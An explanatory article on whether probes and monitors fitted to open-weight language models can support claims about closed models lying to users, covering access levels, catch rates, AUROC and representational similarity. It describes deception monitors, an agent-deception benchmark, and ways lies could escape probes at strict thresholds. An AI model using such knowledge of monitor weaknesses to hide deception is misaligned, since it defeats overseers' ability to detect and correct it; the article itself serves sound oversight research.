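# Whether open-model proxies can justify claims about closed frontier AI systems

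## What outsiders can see of a closed model, and what a probe reads

An open-model proxy is a language model that researchers study in place of one they cannot inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their leading models on servers they control, and customers send text in and get text back through a website or a programming interface (an API). A model that outsiders can reach only in this way is called a closed model. Other developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and examine every step of its computation.

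Suppose an auditor has built a lie detector for open-weight models. It converts the numbers a model computes while answering a question into a score, which tends to be high when the model is lying. A regulator asks the auditor whether a particular closed model lies to its users. The detector cannot run on that model, because the company does not release the internal numbers it needs. Even if the company did release them, the auditor fitted the detector to a different model, which may arrange its numbers differently. Any answer the auditor gives will therefore depend on an assumption about how similar the two models are. The closed model, which the claim is about, is called the target model, and the open-weight model that the auditor studies or runs instead is called the surrogate model.

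### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands long) for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. For example, when a model processes the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon", it computes one vector for "Lyon" at the first layer, another at the second, and so on.

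A linear probe is a second list of numbers, w, of the same length as an activation vector h. Its score is the dot product of the two:

score = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

To find w, researchers collect text they can label, for example honest answers and lies that they instructed a model to tell. They record the model's activations at some layer and fit w so that the lies score high and the honest answers score low. In a toy model with three numbers per vector, h = (2, −1, 0.5) and w = (1, 0, 2) give a score of 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the auditor sets the threshold at 2.5, the probe flags that answer. A real probe scores each token, and researchers often average the scores over a whole reply.

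A probe is specific to one model because each entry of w multiplies a particular coordinate of that model's activations. If another model's activation vectors have a different number of coordinates, the dot product is undefined. Even if the number matches, a given coordinate may not represent the same thing in both models.

A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to a model's activations h while it runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding a direction that separates refusals from helpful replies may make the model refuse harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe. Steering requires a company to give outsiders much more access than probing does, because they must be able to change the activations, not just read a copy.

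A monitor is a probe or other detector that runs on a model in use and has a fixed threshold. For example, a firm might score every reply from its customer-service agent and send those that score above 2.5 to a human reviewer.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The catch rate is the share of true cases that set it off. If it flags 57 of 100 lying transcripts, the catch rate is 57%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that set it off. If it flags 2 of 100 honest replies, the false-alarm rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. A monitor's operating point is the threshold chosen for use, together with the two rates at that threshold.

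AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. An AUROC of 0.98 on lies means that a random lie scores higher than a random honest answer about 98% of the time.

A probe with a high AUROC may still be far from a finished monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools under pressure, gives a clear example. The researchers ran the text of records of Google's closed Gemini model at work through the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash, a method called surrogate reading, and trained probes on the open model's activations at layer 27. The probe for falsification, one of three kinds of deception in the benchmark, reached an AUROC of 0.979. With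 the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying records. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at the 2% setting.

Halving the false alarms cut the number of lies caught by two thirds. This loss doesn't show up in AUROC, which averages over every threshold, including many that would raise more alarms than a reviewer could check. A usable monitor has to keep false alarms rare, and under that constraint a few harmless turns with very high scores are enough to push the threshold above the scores of most lies.

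*AgentDecept* also counts false alarms per turn but successes per record, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If any single turn can raise the alarm, and if turns were independent, a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate per turn would flag a harmless 50-turn record with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The true figure will differ because turns in one conversation are surely not independent, but readers still need to know whether a false-alarm rate is per turn or per record.

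### The ladder of access

How an auditor can investigate lying depends on what the company provides. The table is ordered roughly from least access to most, except that information about training comes last because a company can grant or refuse it at any level of access.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it adds on the question of lying |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model's reply to any prompt | The auditor can check replies against known facts, or replay them through an open model |
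| Log-probabilities | The (logarithm of the) probability the model gave each token, sometimes with the runners-up | How close the model came to a different answer |
| Raw chain of thought | The full reasoning text the model writes before its answer | A plan to mislead, if the model writes one down |
| Activations | The internal vectors for chosen texts | A probe can run on the target model itself |
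| Full white-box access | Weights, gradients, fine-tuning, and activations the outsider can alter | Steering, retraining and stress tests |
| Information about training | Data sources, curation, fine-tuning, safety training | Grounds for judging how alike surrogate and target are |

These levels of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but papers define the terms differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while the glossary in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists it under grey-box. Charnock and colleagues classify a limited view of activations as grey-box access, and the ability to view and change them as white-box. They also allow for white-box work through an interface, with the weights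 staying on the developer's servers, whereas Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as full visibility into weights, architecture and training data. A contract that promises an auditor "grey-box access" might not let the auditor run a probe, so it is safer for the contract to list exactly what the auditor can access.

Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model as a separate scale from access to it. At the low end, a company discloses excluded topics and the document that sets out how the model should behave. At the high end, it discloses what is in the dataset and how it filtered the data and generated synthetic text. They combine access and information into three levels, from AL1 (black-box, minimal information) to AL3 (white-box, comprehensive information). They say external evaluators often get only black-box access. They also explain that greater access carries risks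 for the company, because even log-probabilities can let an outsider work out details such as the width of a model's hidden layers.

### What leading closed models expose to the public

Members of the public have less access than many evaluators, and they have lost some of the access they once had. In mid-2026, *Surrogate Fidelity* compared open and closed models on reading and reasoning questions. It left out the whole Claude and GPT-5 families on the ground that neither gives end users log-probabilities. The closed models it included, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and models from the Gemini family, returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. This was enough to compare the models' predictions and which parts of the input drove them, but the paper reports no comparisons of internal mechanism for any closed model.

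The exclusion was somewhat too broad for GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a log-probability for each token the model produced. They also reported that requests for two or more alternatives per token often failed with a server error, except on GPT-5.1. The user who opened the thread had switched reasoning off. These are customers' tests, and OpenAI may never have meant to promise the feature.

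The current flagships still do not provide log-probabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Changelog* (2026) noted that the model does not support them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave log-probabilities out of their requests whenever reasoning is on, and neither Astra nor GPT-6.1 Sol lets them turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do let them turn it off, which implies that log-probabilities are still available from those models. However, these would describe the model answering without reasoning, which is a poor guide to an agent that plans for several minutes before it acts. Claude's position has not visibly changed. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of its compatibility guide, records that the log-probability field is always empty in the interface Anthropic offers for software written for OpenAI's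 models.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shows the public the raw chain of thought of its closed models. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers who ask for Claude's reasoning get a summary written by a different model. On the newest models, the summary is hidden unless the customer requests it, and some of these models may also refuse prompts that try to draw the reasoning out into the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5, describes a similar policy of optional summaries and no raw reasoning, and OpenAI's list of what is new in GPT-6 includes no change to it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* contrasts the company's hosted models with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which does return the raw text.

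This matters particularly for surrogate readings. An auditor who replays a closed model's public transcript through an open model lacks the longest and perhaps most informative part of the text. If the auditor fills the gap with the summary, the replayed text will include a third model's writing.

### What stays unknown

Outsiders also know little about how companies design and train their closed models. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, add that a customer of a closed model is often dealing with a system rather than a single model. That system may include a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the user's text), filters on the output, web search, more than one language model, and an undisclosed rule for picking each token. If a closed system declines to repeat a falsehood,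 a filter may be the reason. A probe fitted to a surrogate's activations can't detect that filter, so the surrogate and target can differ even when the underlying models are much alike.

The components can also interrupt a test. OpenAI's systems now check GPT-6 Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment, and according to OpenAI's release notes, such a check can stop a conversation for review. If an auditor sees a deceptive run end early, that result reflects the monitoring as well as Astra.

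The model on sale today may not be the one outsiders tested last month, and they may not be told of the change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI regularly repoints its chat-latest label to new model versions, and did so in June, August and October 2026. On 25 September it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, three days after their release, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models cannot support claims about internal mechanism, and that open-weight models support them only sometimes, since some questions also need the training data or code.

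The surrogate is also usually the less capable model. How far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on the benchmark and changes with each release. Brundage and colleagues call a model "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks, so an open-weight model could qualify while trailing the leader by many months. An auditor needs to know whether the surrogate can do the specific task at issue in the claim, and a measure of general lag is of limited use for that. If a closed model misleads its user through a subtle piece of accounting that the open model cannot follow, the open model's activations may carry no trace of the deceit.

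Some people think open models are good enough stand-ins for closed ones. They argue that separately trained models come to represent the same things in corresponding ways, so findings from open models should carry over to closed ones. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, want deeper access because they think assurance about a closed model has to rest on non-public information about that model, including its internals.

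## Stating the claim and choosing the route from open model to closed model

A regulator who asks whether a closed model lies to its users could have any of several claims in mind, and evidence from an open model can support some of them much better than others. It helps to write down the exact claim before choosing a method.

- A possibility claim holds that something can happen in models of this kind. Example: a language model trained to be helpful can still mislead a customer to close a sale.
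- A method claim holds that a technique works in general. Example: probes fitted on lies that researchers instructed a model to tell also pick out lies that nobody asked for.
- A feature claim holds that the target model has a certain internal feature. Example: at some layer of the closed model, one direction separates its lies from its honest answers.
- A catch-rate claim holds that a monitor on the target catches a stated share of cases. Example: with false alarms on 1% of honest replies, the monitor catches 80% of the closed model's lies about refunds.
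- An absence claim holds that the target lacks a dangerous property. Example: the closed model will not deceive customers about refunds in any situation it meets in use.

Open-model evidence is strongest for claims that something is possible, because one case is enough. If a single open model misleads a customer, then language models can mislead customers. But if researchers had to train the model to lie, they have shown that such training can produce lying, not that ordinary commercial training does.

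A method claim needs evidence from several models, and it matters where they come from. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of philosopher Daniel Steel's book on extrapolation, Russo (2009) points out that the usual definition of external validity conflates generalizing from a sample to the larger population with generalizing to populations that nobody studied. Ten open-weight models are a non-random sample of open-weight models. Closed models are arguably a different population, with other developers and undisclosed training data, so ten successes are weaker evidence about them than about other open-weight models.

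The remaining claims are about one particular model, which changes what makes a good proxy. *Exemplary and Surrogate Models* draws this distinction in biology. Zebrafish serve as examples of vertebrates, while rodents serve both as examples of vertebrates and as stand-ins for humans. Biologists should choose a species differently for each role. An auditor making a method claim wants typical and varied open models, but one making a claim about GPT-6 Astra wants a model that resembles Astra in whatever respect the claim depends on, even if it is otherwise unusual.

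Catch-rate claims need more evidence than feature claims because they depend on a threshold. The toy probe flags any answer scoring above 2.5. Suppose every score is 1 lower on the closed model, for lies and honest answers alike. The ranking of answers is unchanged, so the AUROC is the same and the feature claim is still true. But a lie that would have scored 3 now scores 2, so the monitor misses it, and testing on the open model can't reveal this shift.

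Absence claims are the hardest to support, partly because the evidence for them is often that a detector raised no alarm. Suppose the closed model tells ten lies in a batch of conversations and the monitor flags none of them. If the monitor catches 57% of the model's lies, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing all ten is 0.43¹⁰, or about 0.02%. If it catches only 5%, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An auditor who measured the 57% on an open model doesn't know which rate applies to the closed one. Even a monitor with a well-measured catch rate has been run only in the situations someone tried, but an absence claim also covers the rest.

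Refuting an absence claim is much easier and doesn't require an open model. One transcript in which the closed model deceives a user is enough. Michaelov and colleagues likewise accept closed models as a source of existence proofs, and note that even one documented pattern of harmful behaviour can matter in practice. An auditor who suspects that a closed model misleads people should therefore try to elicit the behaviour from that model before turning to an open one.

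### Four routes and what each needs from the target

The easiest route is analogy, in which the auditor studies open models and argues that the closed one is similar. This requires no access to the closed model. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, a review of how biologists justify learning about one species from another, warns that such arguments are difficult to establish conclusively. It describes an influential view that shared relations support an analogy better than shared traits do. On that view, evidence that the same change in training shifts two language models in the same way would count for more than similar architectures and shared training on web text.

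Surrogate reading requires the target's text, which the auditor replays through an open model. The score reflects how the open model represents the closed model's words, so it can't establish a feature claim about the closed model. It can support a catch-rate claim if the auditor has transcripts from the target with known labels. *AgentDecept* reports catch rates of this kind for Gemini's records, using only an open model's activations.

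A transferred probe requires the target's activations at two points. The auditor fits a probe w on the open model, then runs the same texts through both models and uses the paired activations to fit a transfer map A, which converts the closed model's vectors into approximate open-model vectors. To score a new reply, the auditor takes the closed model's activation vector h and computes

score = w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h

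The right-hand side shows that, with a linear map, the auditor can convert the probe once instead of converting every vector, but the formula contains h either way.

An outsider who has only text therefore cannot run a transferred probe at all. Better maps or larger open models won't help, because the probe takes the closed model's activations as input. If the auditor substitutes the open model's own activations on the same text, the method becomes surrogate reading, with that method's limits. If a company supplies activations only while the auditor fits the map, the auditor is left with a converted probe and no activations to run it on. The company could run the probe itself and send back the scores, but the auditor would have to trust them.

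Experiments that transfer a probe from one open model to another support a claim about the method, and they may persuade a company that access is worth granting, but they do not give the public a monitor for Astra.

The last route is to train a probe on the target itself, which requires its activations and labelled cases. An auditor can easily get labels for some kinds of lie by asking factual questions and instructing the model to answer half of them falsely, but labels are hard to get for lies that the model tells rarely and without instruction. A transferred probe can be trained without labelled cases from the target, but an auditor still needs them to measure its catch rate on the target.

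| Claim | Analogy (needs nothing from the target) | Surrogate reading (needs its text) | Transferred probe (needs its activations, for fitting and for running) | Probe trained on the target (needs its activations and labelled cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible in models of this kind | Sufficient | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Method works in general | Good support if the open models are varied | Tests surrogate reading only | Adds a closed model to the sample | Adds a closed model to the sample |
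| Target has a certain internal feature | Suggests a hypothesis | Suggests a hypothesis | Good evidence if the probe separates labelled cases from the target | Direct evidence, on cases kept out of training |
| Monitor catches a stated share | No support for a specific figure | Possible for a monitor that reads text, with labelled transcripts from the target | Possible after testing on labelled cases from the target | Possible, on cases kept out of training |
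| Target lacks a dangerous property | Very weak | Can turn up counterexamples; silence is weak evidence | Partial support once the catch rate is measured | Partial support, usually the strongest of the four |

No route establishes an absence claim by itself. The table also depends on the labels being right and on the probe detecting lying rather than something that accompanies it, such as a nervous tone in the training examples.

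### Three problems with text-only access

Michaelov and colleagues identify three obstacles to drawing scientific conclusions about closed models. The first, the versioning problem, is that companies change the model behind a name and retire old versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 from the prime-number test is still available, so nobody can repeat that part of the test. A provider could reduce the problem by letting users select an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving credible assurances that it does both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all three.

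A transferred probe relies on a map between the open model's activations and the closed model's. The auditor can keep a copy of the open model indefinitely, but the company may update the closed one at any time. A map fitted to the closed model's activations in September may not fit the October model, so a claim that relies on the map should give the closed model's version and date.

The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't tell which part of a closed system produced a behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a language model that does better at arithmetic with a calculator than without one. They currently see no reliable way around this problem, though a provider could host the bare language model. If the versioning problem were solved, outsiders could evaluate the product as a whole without explaining its behaviour. That may be all a regulator needs for a catch-rate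 claim about a product, but it isn't enough for a feature claim about a model.

The information restriction problem is that many measurements need more than a model's text output. An auditor can ask a model how likely its second-choice diagnosis is, but nothing guarantees that the number it writes matches the probability it computes. Michaelov and colleagues also describe a test of physical common sense in which a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something. Researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves", which is unusual but would work, and "water", which would not. The model's most likely continuation might be neither word, in which case its text output wouldn't show which of the two it gives the higher probability.

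Michaelov and colleagues conclude from these problems that closed models can support evaluation, comparison and behaviour-based interpretability only in principle, if someone mitigates the relevant problems.

Their stricter verdict on mechanistic interpretability, that closed models cannot support it at all, depends on defining a closed model as a system that takes in text and gives out text. It therefore rules out feature claims based on a closed model's text alone, but not feature claims about commercial models made by an auditor who receives activations from the company. That auditor would still have to ask which version the activations came from and which component of the system computed them.

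### The extrapolator's circle

An auditor who can't see a closed model's internals has to argue from its resemblance to an open model. Biomedical researchers have long faced the same difficulty when they test chemicals on rats to learn about people. In *Causal Disanalogy I*, LaFollette and Shanks (1996) set out three conditions for such an inference. The properties that rats and humans share must be causal, those properties must be causally connected to the effect in question, and the two species must have no causally relevant differences. LaFollette and Shanks argue that researchers can't simply assume the last condition and don't know whether it holds before they test humans.

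They also argue that similar function is poor evidence of similar mechanism. Bats and butterflies both fly, but their wings evolved separately. *Surrogate Fidelity* gives some reason for the same caution with language models, since it found that models that give the same answer often base it on different parts of the input.

Steel named the resulting difficulty the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) illustrates it with a simple chain in which X causes Y by way of Z in one population. To justify extending this to a second population, a researcher might check that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But a researcher who has checked both steps already knows that X causes Y in the second population, so the study of the first was unnecessary.

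For a lie detector, the chain might run from an incentive to deceive, through a pattern in middle-layer activations, to a false answer. The auditor wants to use the open model to learn about the middle step in the closed one. But to know that the open model is a good guide to that step, the auditor would need to see the closed model's activations, and an auditor who can see them may not need the open model.

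The circle doesn't affect possibility claims, since they don't concern a particular target. Researchers can also still use open models as a source of hypotheses. LaFollette and Shanks distinguish using animals to suggest ideas from using them to predict what will happen in humans, and they object mainly to prediction.

### How far Steel's reply carries over

Steel replies that the researcher needs to compare the two mechanisms only where they are likely to differ significantly, and so doesn't need to know the whole mechanism in the target. He calls this method comparative process tracing.

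His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes the case in some detail. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too. Nobody could ethically run the experiment on people, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Together with evidence from cultured cells, this indicated that the rat was the better guide to humans.

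Khosrowi explains that so few comparisons can be enough if some late stage in the chain is a bottleneck, which any effect of the poison must pass through before it can cause cancer. If exposure changes that stage in humans, differences at earlier stages did not block the effect, and the researcher can ignore them.

A language model does have a bottleneck of this kind. Everything that influences its next word must pass through the probabilities it computes for the possible next tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* shows how log-probabilities give a view of the last internal stage. If z is the model's final, normalized activation vector and u_yes and u_no are the learned vectors for two possible answers, then

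log P(yes) − log P(no) = z·(u_yes − u_no)

An auditor with access to both log-probabilities can therefore measure one component of z without seeing z. Suppose pressure to meet a sales target makes an open model more likely to say falsely that a ticket is refundable. The auditor could check whether the same pressure raises the odds of the false answer in a closed model, even when that model still answers honestly.

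This would be a sound use of Steel's method, but the auditor would hardly need the open model, because applying the pressure and measuring the result tests the closed model directly. Researchers can't give people aflatoxin to see what happens, but an auditor can usually put a chatbot under sales pressure, so behavioural claims about closed models often don't need extrapolation.

Steel's reasoning breaks down for claims about a sealed model's internals, because those claims depend on the mechanism. Russo notes that Steel's theorem lets a researcher infer that a cause has a positive effect in the target, but objects that it doesn't identify the mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same statistics. For aflatoxin, a difference upstream of the bottleneck doesn't undermine the inference if the effect still gets through, but for a probe it may. Two models could both separate lies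 from honest answers and produce the same probabilities, yet store the distinction along different directions at the layer where the probe reads. A probe trained on the first model would then fail on the second, and nothing downstream of that layer would reveal why. Researchers therefore most need to compare the models in the part they can't inspect.

There is also no obvious way to bound a probe's performance. Trott observes that aflatoxin left fewer marks on DNA in living rats than in cultured human cells, so the effect in rats might be a lower bound for the effect in humans. He notes that comparing live animals with cultured cells could be misleading. A catch rate measured on an open model gives no similar bound, because a more capable closed model might represent its lies more distinctly or produce subtler ones that the probe misses.

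Steel's reply works much better if the company gives the auditor limited access to the closed model's internals. The human cells in the aflatoxin research were a small sample of the target, studied in isolation. The equivalent would be the closed model's activations at one layer for a few hundred labelled texts. With these, the auditor could check whether the transferred probe ranks lies above honest answers and whether the threshold needs adjusting. The circle partly returns, because the same data might be enough to train a new probe without the open model. But an auditor may have enough labelled texts to test a probe and too few to train a good one, in which case the open model still contributes something.

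Even then, the evidence may not extend to situations that have yet to arise. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect already observed in the target from predicting the effect of something new. With aflatoxin, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans. He contrasts this with a plan to hand out mosquito nets in a region that has never had them. The nets reduce malaria only if people install them, and existing data from the region can't show whether they will. An absence claim about a closed model is often a prediction of this second kind. If nobody has yet let the model approve refunds without supervision, its past transcripts may contain no sign of what it would do.

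Khosrowi suggests asking local people how they would use the nets, but warns that they may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour. An auditor can also ask a closed model what it would do, but the answer is weak evidence when the question is whether the model lies.

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* argues that Steel does not escape the circle even in biology. Steel judges where differences are likely from what researchers already know about similar mechanisms in related organisms. For aflatoxin, that knowledge pointed to metabolism. An auditor of language models would need comparable knowledge of which internal features separately trained models tend to share and which training choices change them. Researchers can build that knowledge on open models, where they can inspect both models in every comparison.

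## Testing the assumption that models share their internal features

The case for using open models as stand-ins for closed ones usually depends on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models share their internal features.

The strongest argument for this assumption is that language models should develop similar internal features as they improve. Open and closed models learn from much of the same public text, and their developers want them to do much the same jobs. The text describes one world, and there may be only a few good ways for a network to organize what it learns about that world. By this argument, if every capable open model that researchers have examined has an internal direction that separates lies from honest answers, a capable closed model probably has one too.

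### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give the best-known defence of this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, despite having different training data and objectives, and even when they process different media such as images and text.

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Any representation that is good enough for twenty tasks is also good enough for the first ten of them, but not vice versa, so adding tasks can only shrink the set of workable representations. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express and find it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour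 simple fits, and they expect this tendency to strengthen with size. This should help the auditor, because the closed models that regulators worry about are large and general, and so should have converged furthest.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealized world. Their learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such learner gives observations a and b vectors whose dot product is

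log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If two words each appear in 10% of passages, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 4%, the dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. The log term depends only on how often things occur together, so two ideal learners end up with the same pattern of dot products. The derivation assumes that an observation captures everything about the event behind it, but a caption doesn't capture everything in a photograph. It also covers only a particular family of learners, while chatbots mostly learn by predicting the next token.

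Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images. However, the highest similarity score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether this meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

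They also review experiments that come closer to an auditor's problem. In model stitching, researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a fitted layer that translates between them. If the combined network works well, the two had compatible representations at that point. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together vision networks trained on different image collections and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. This is a reason for caution about carrying over an abstract feature like deception from one model to another, since a network presumably computes such features well after its first few layers.

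### Two ways to score similarity

Researchers compare two models' activations by running the same texts through both models and checking how similarly they arrange the texts relative to one another. They can't compare the activations coordinate by coordinate, for the same reason that a probe trained on one model doesn't fit another.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the simpler of the two common scores. For each text, the researcher lists the k other texts whose vectors are closest to it in model A, then does the same in model B, and counts how many texts appear on both lists. Dividing by k and averaging over all n texts gives

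overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the list for text i in model A. A score of 1 means that the lists always match.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of texts instead of only close ones. The researcher first subtracts each model's average vector from all its vectors, then fills an n-by-n table K with the dot products between every pair of texts. CKA compares the two tables:

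CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. The denominator is the product of the tables' sizes, where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves the score unchanged.

The two scores can disagree sharply. Here are six texts in two toy models that compute a single number for each text.

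| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, first text | 0 | 0 |
| Refunds, second text | 1 | 1 |
| Recipes, first text | 10 | 20 |
| Recipes, second text | 11 | 21 |
| Football, first text | 20 | 10 |
| Football, second text | 21 | 11 |

With k = 1, the overlap is perfect because each text's nearest neighbour in both models is the other text on its subject. With one number per text, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns, about 0.25. Both models group the same texts together but arrange the groups differently.

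A probe with a threshold of 15 picks out the football texts in model A but the recipes in model B. Rescaling can't fix this, because the football texts lie in the middle in model B and a single threshold can't isolate the middle group. This toy example exaggerates the problem, since real activations have thousands of coordinates and therefore far more room for a direction that separates the football texts. But it shows that shared neighbours alone don't guarantee that a linear probe will work in both models.

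### The dispute over chance

A similarity score means little without knowing what unrelated models would score. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 image–caption pairs. A score of 0.16 is therefore about 16 times chance. It means that the two models share, on average, 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance.

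Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA grows with the ratio of a vector's length to the number of texts. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so they can look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each produce 1,024 comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

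Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep model A's items in order and randomly reorder model B's, so that a caption no longer lines up with its own image, and compute the score again. After 200 shuffles they know how high scores go by luck, and they set a threshold τ that luck exceeds at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

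When the reported score is the best over all layers, they take the best over all layers in every shuffle too.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Neighbour overlap barely changed, with a correlation near 0.85 before and after. A version of CKA restricted to small distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. They say their results show whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence, but don't prove or disprove it.

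Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object to how the calibration treats layers. The chance level of neighbour overlap is the same at every layer, but the chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its vectors vary substantially. If two layers have effective dimensions of 100 and 400 and there are 1,024 items, the CKA expected by chance is √(100 × 400)/1,023, or about 0.2. When researchers shuffle the items and take the best score over all layers, the layers with the largest effective dimension mostly determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers where the two models really match.

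Calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one. For example, a small model might have a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a large one has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.38 to 0.27.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. In each of four language model families, they measured the correlation between a model's size and its best-layer CKA with vision models.

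| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend did not change direction in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

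Their own LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. Their results also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. The BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with the preparation that Huh and colleagues used, but −1.00 and −0.92 with a plainer one. In this family, a seemingly minor choice therefore reversed even the trend in neighbour overlap, which Gröger and colleagues found robust.

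A third group thinks the contrast between local and global is the wrong one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each. Models increasingly agreed on which links belong to this network, even though it spans the whole collection, but agreed much less when the lengths of the links also had to match. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour. If so, this measure mostly repeats the local result.

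For an auditor, the main problem with all these studies is that they mostly compare language models with vision models. Two language models have much more in common, so the scores may understate their similarity. Shi and colleagues also included pairs of small Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The neighbour overlap within these pairs hardly changed as the number of test items grew from 256 to 16,384, while the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But an open model and a closed one from another company differ in far more than the seed.

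### From a similarity score to one named feature

None of these studies tested a lie feature. What could an auditor infer about one under each side's view?

If two models had converged completely, their tables of dot products would match exactly up to scale, and one model's vectors would be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's. Any direction that separated lies from honest answers in the open model would then have an exact counterpart in the closed one, at least for the texts in the table. Nobody claims to have found such a match. Huh and colleagues predict a tendency toward it, but two models can have a high CKA even when one lacks the feature that matters. For example, if two models are identical except that one has an extra lie feature, unrelated to everything else, whose own table is a tenth the size of the rest, the CKA between them is 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995.

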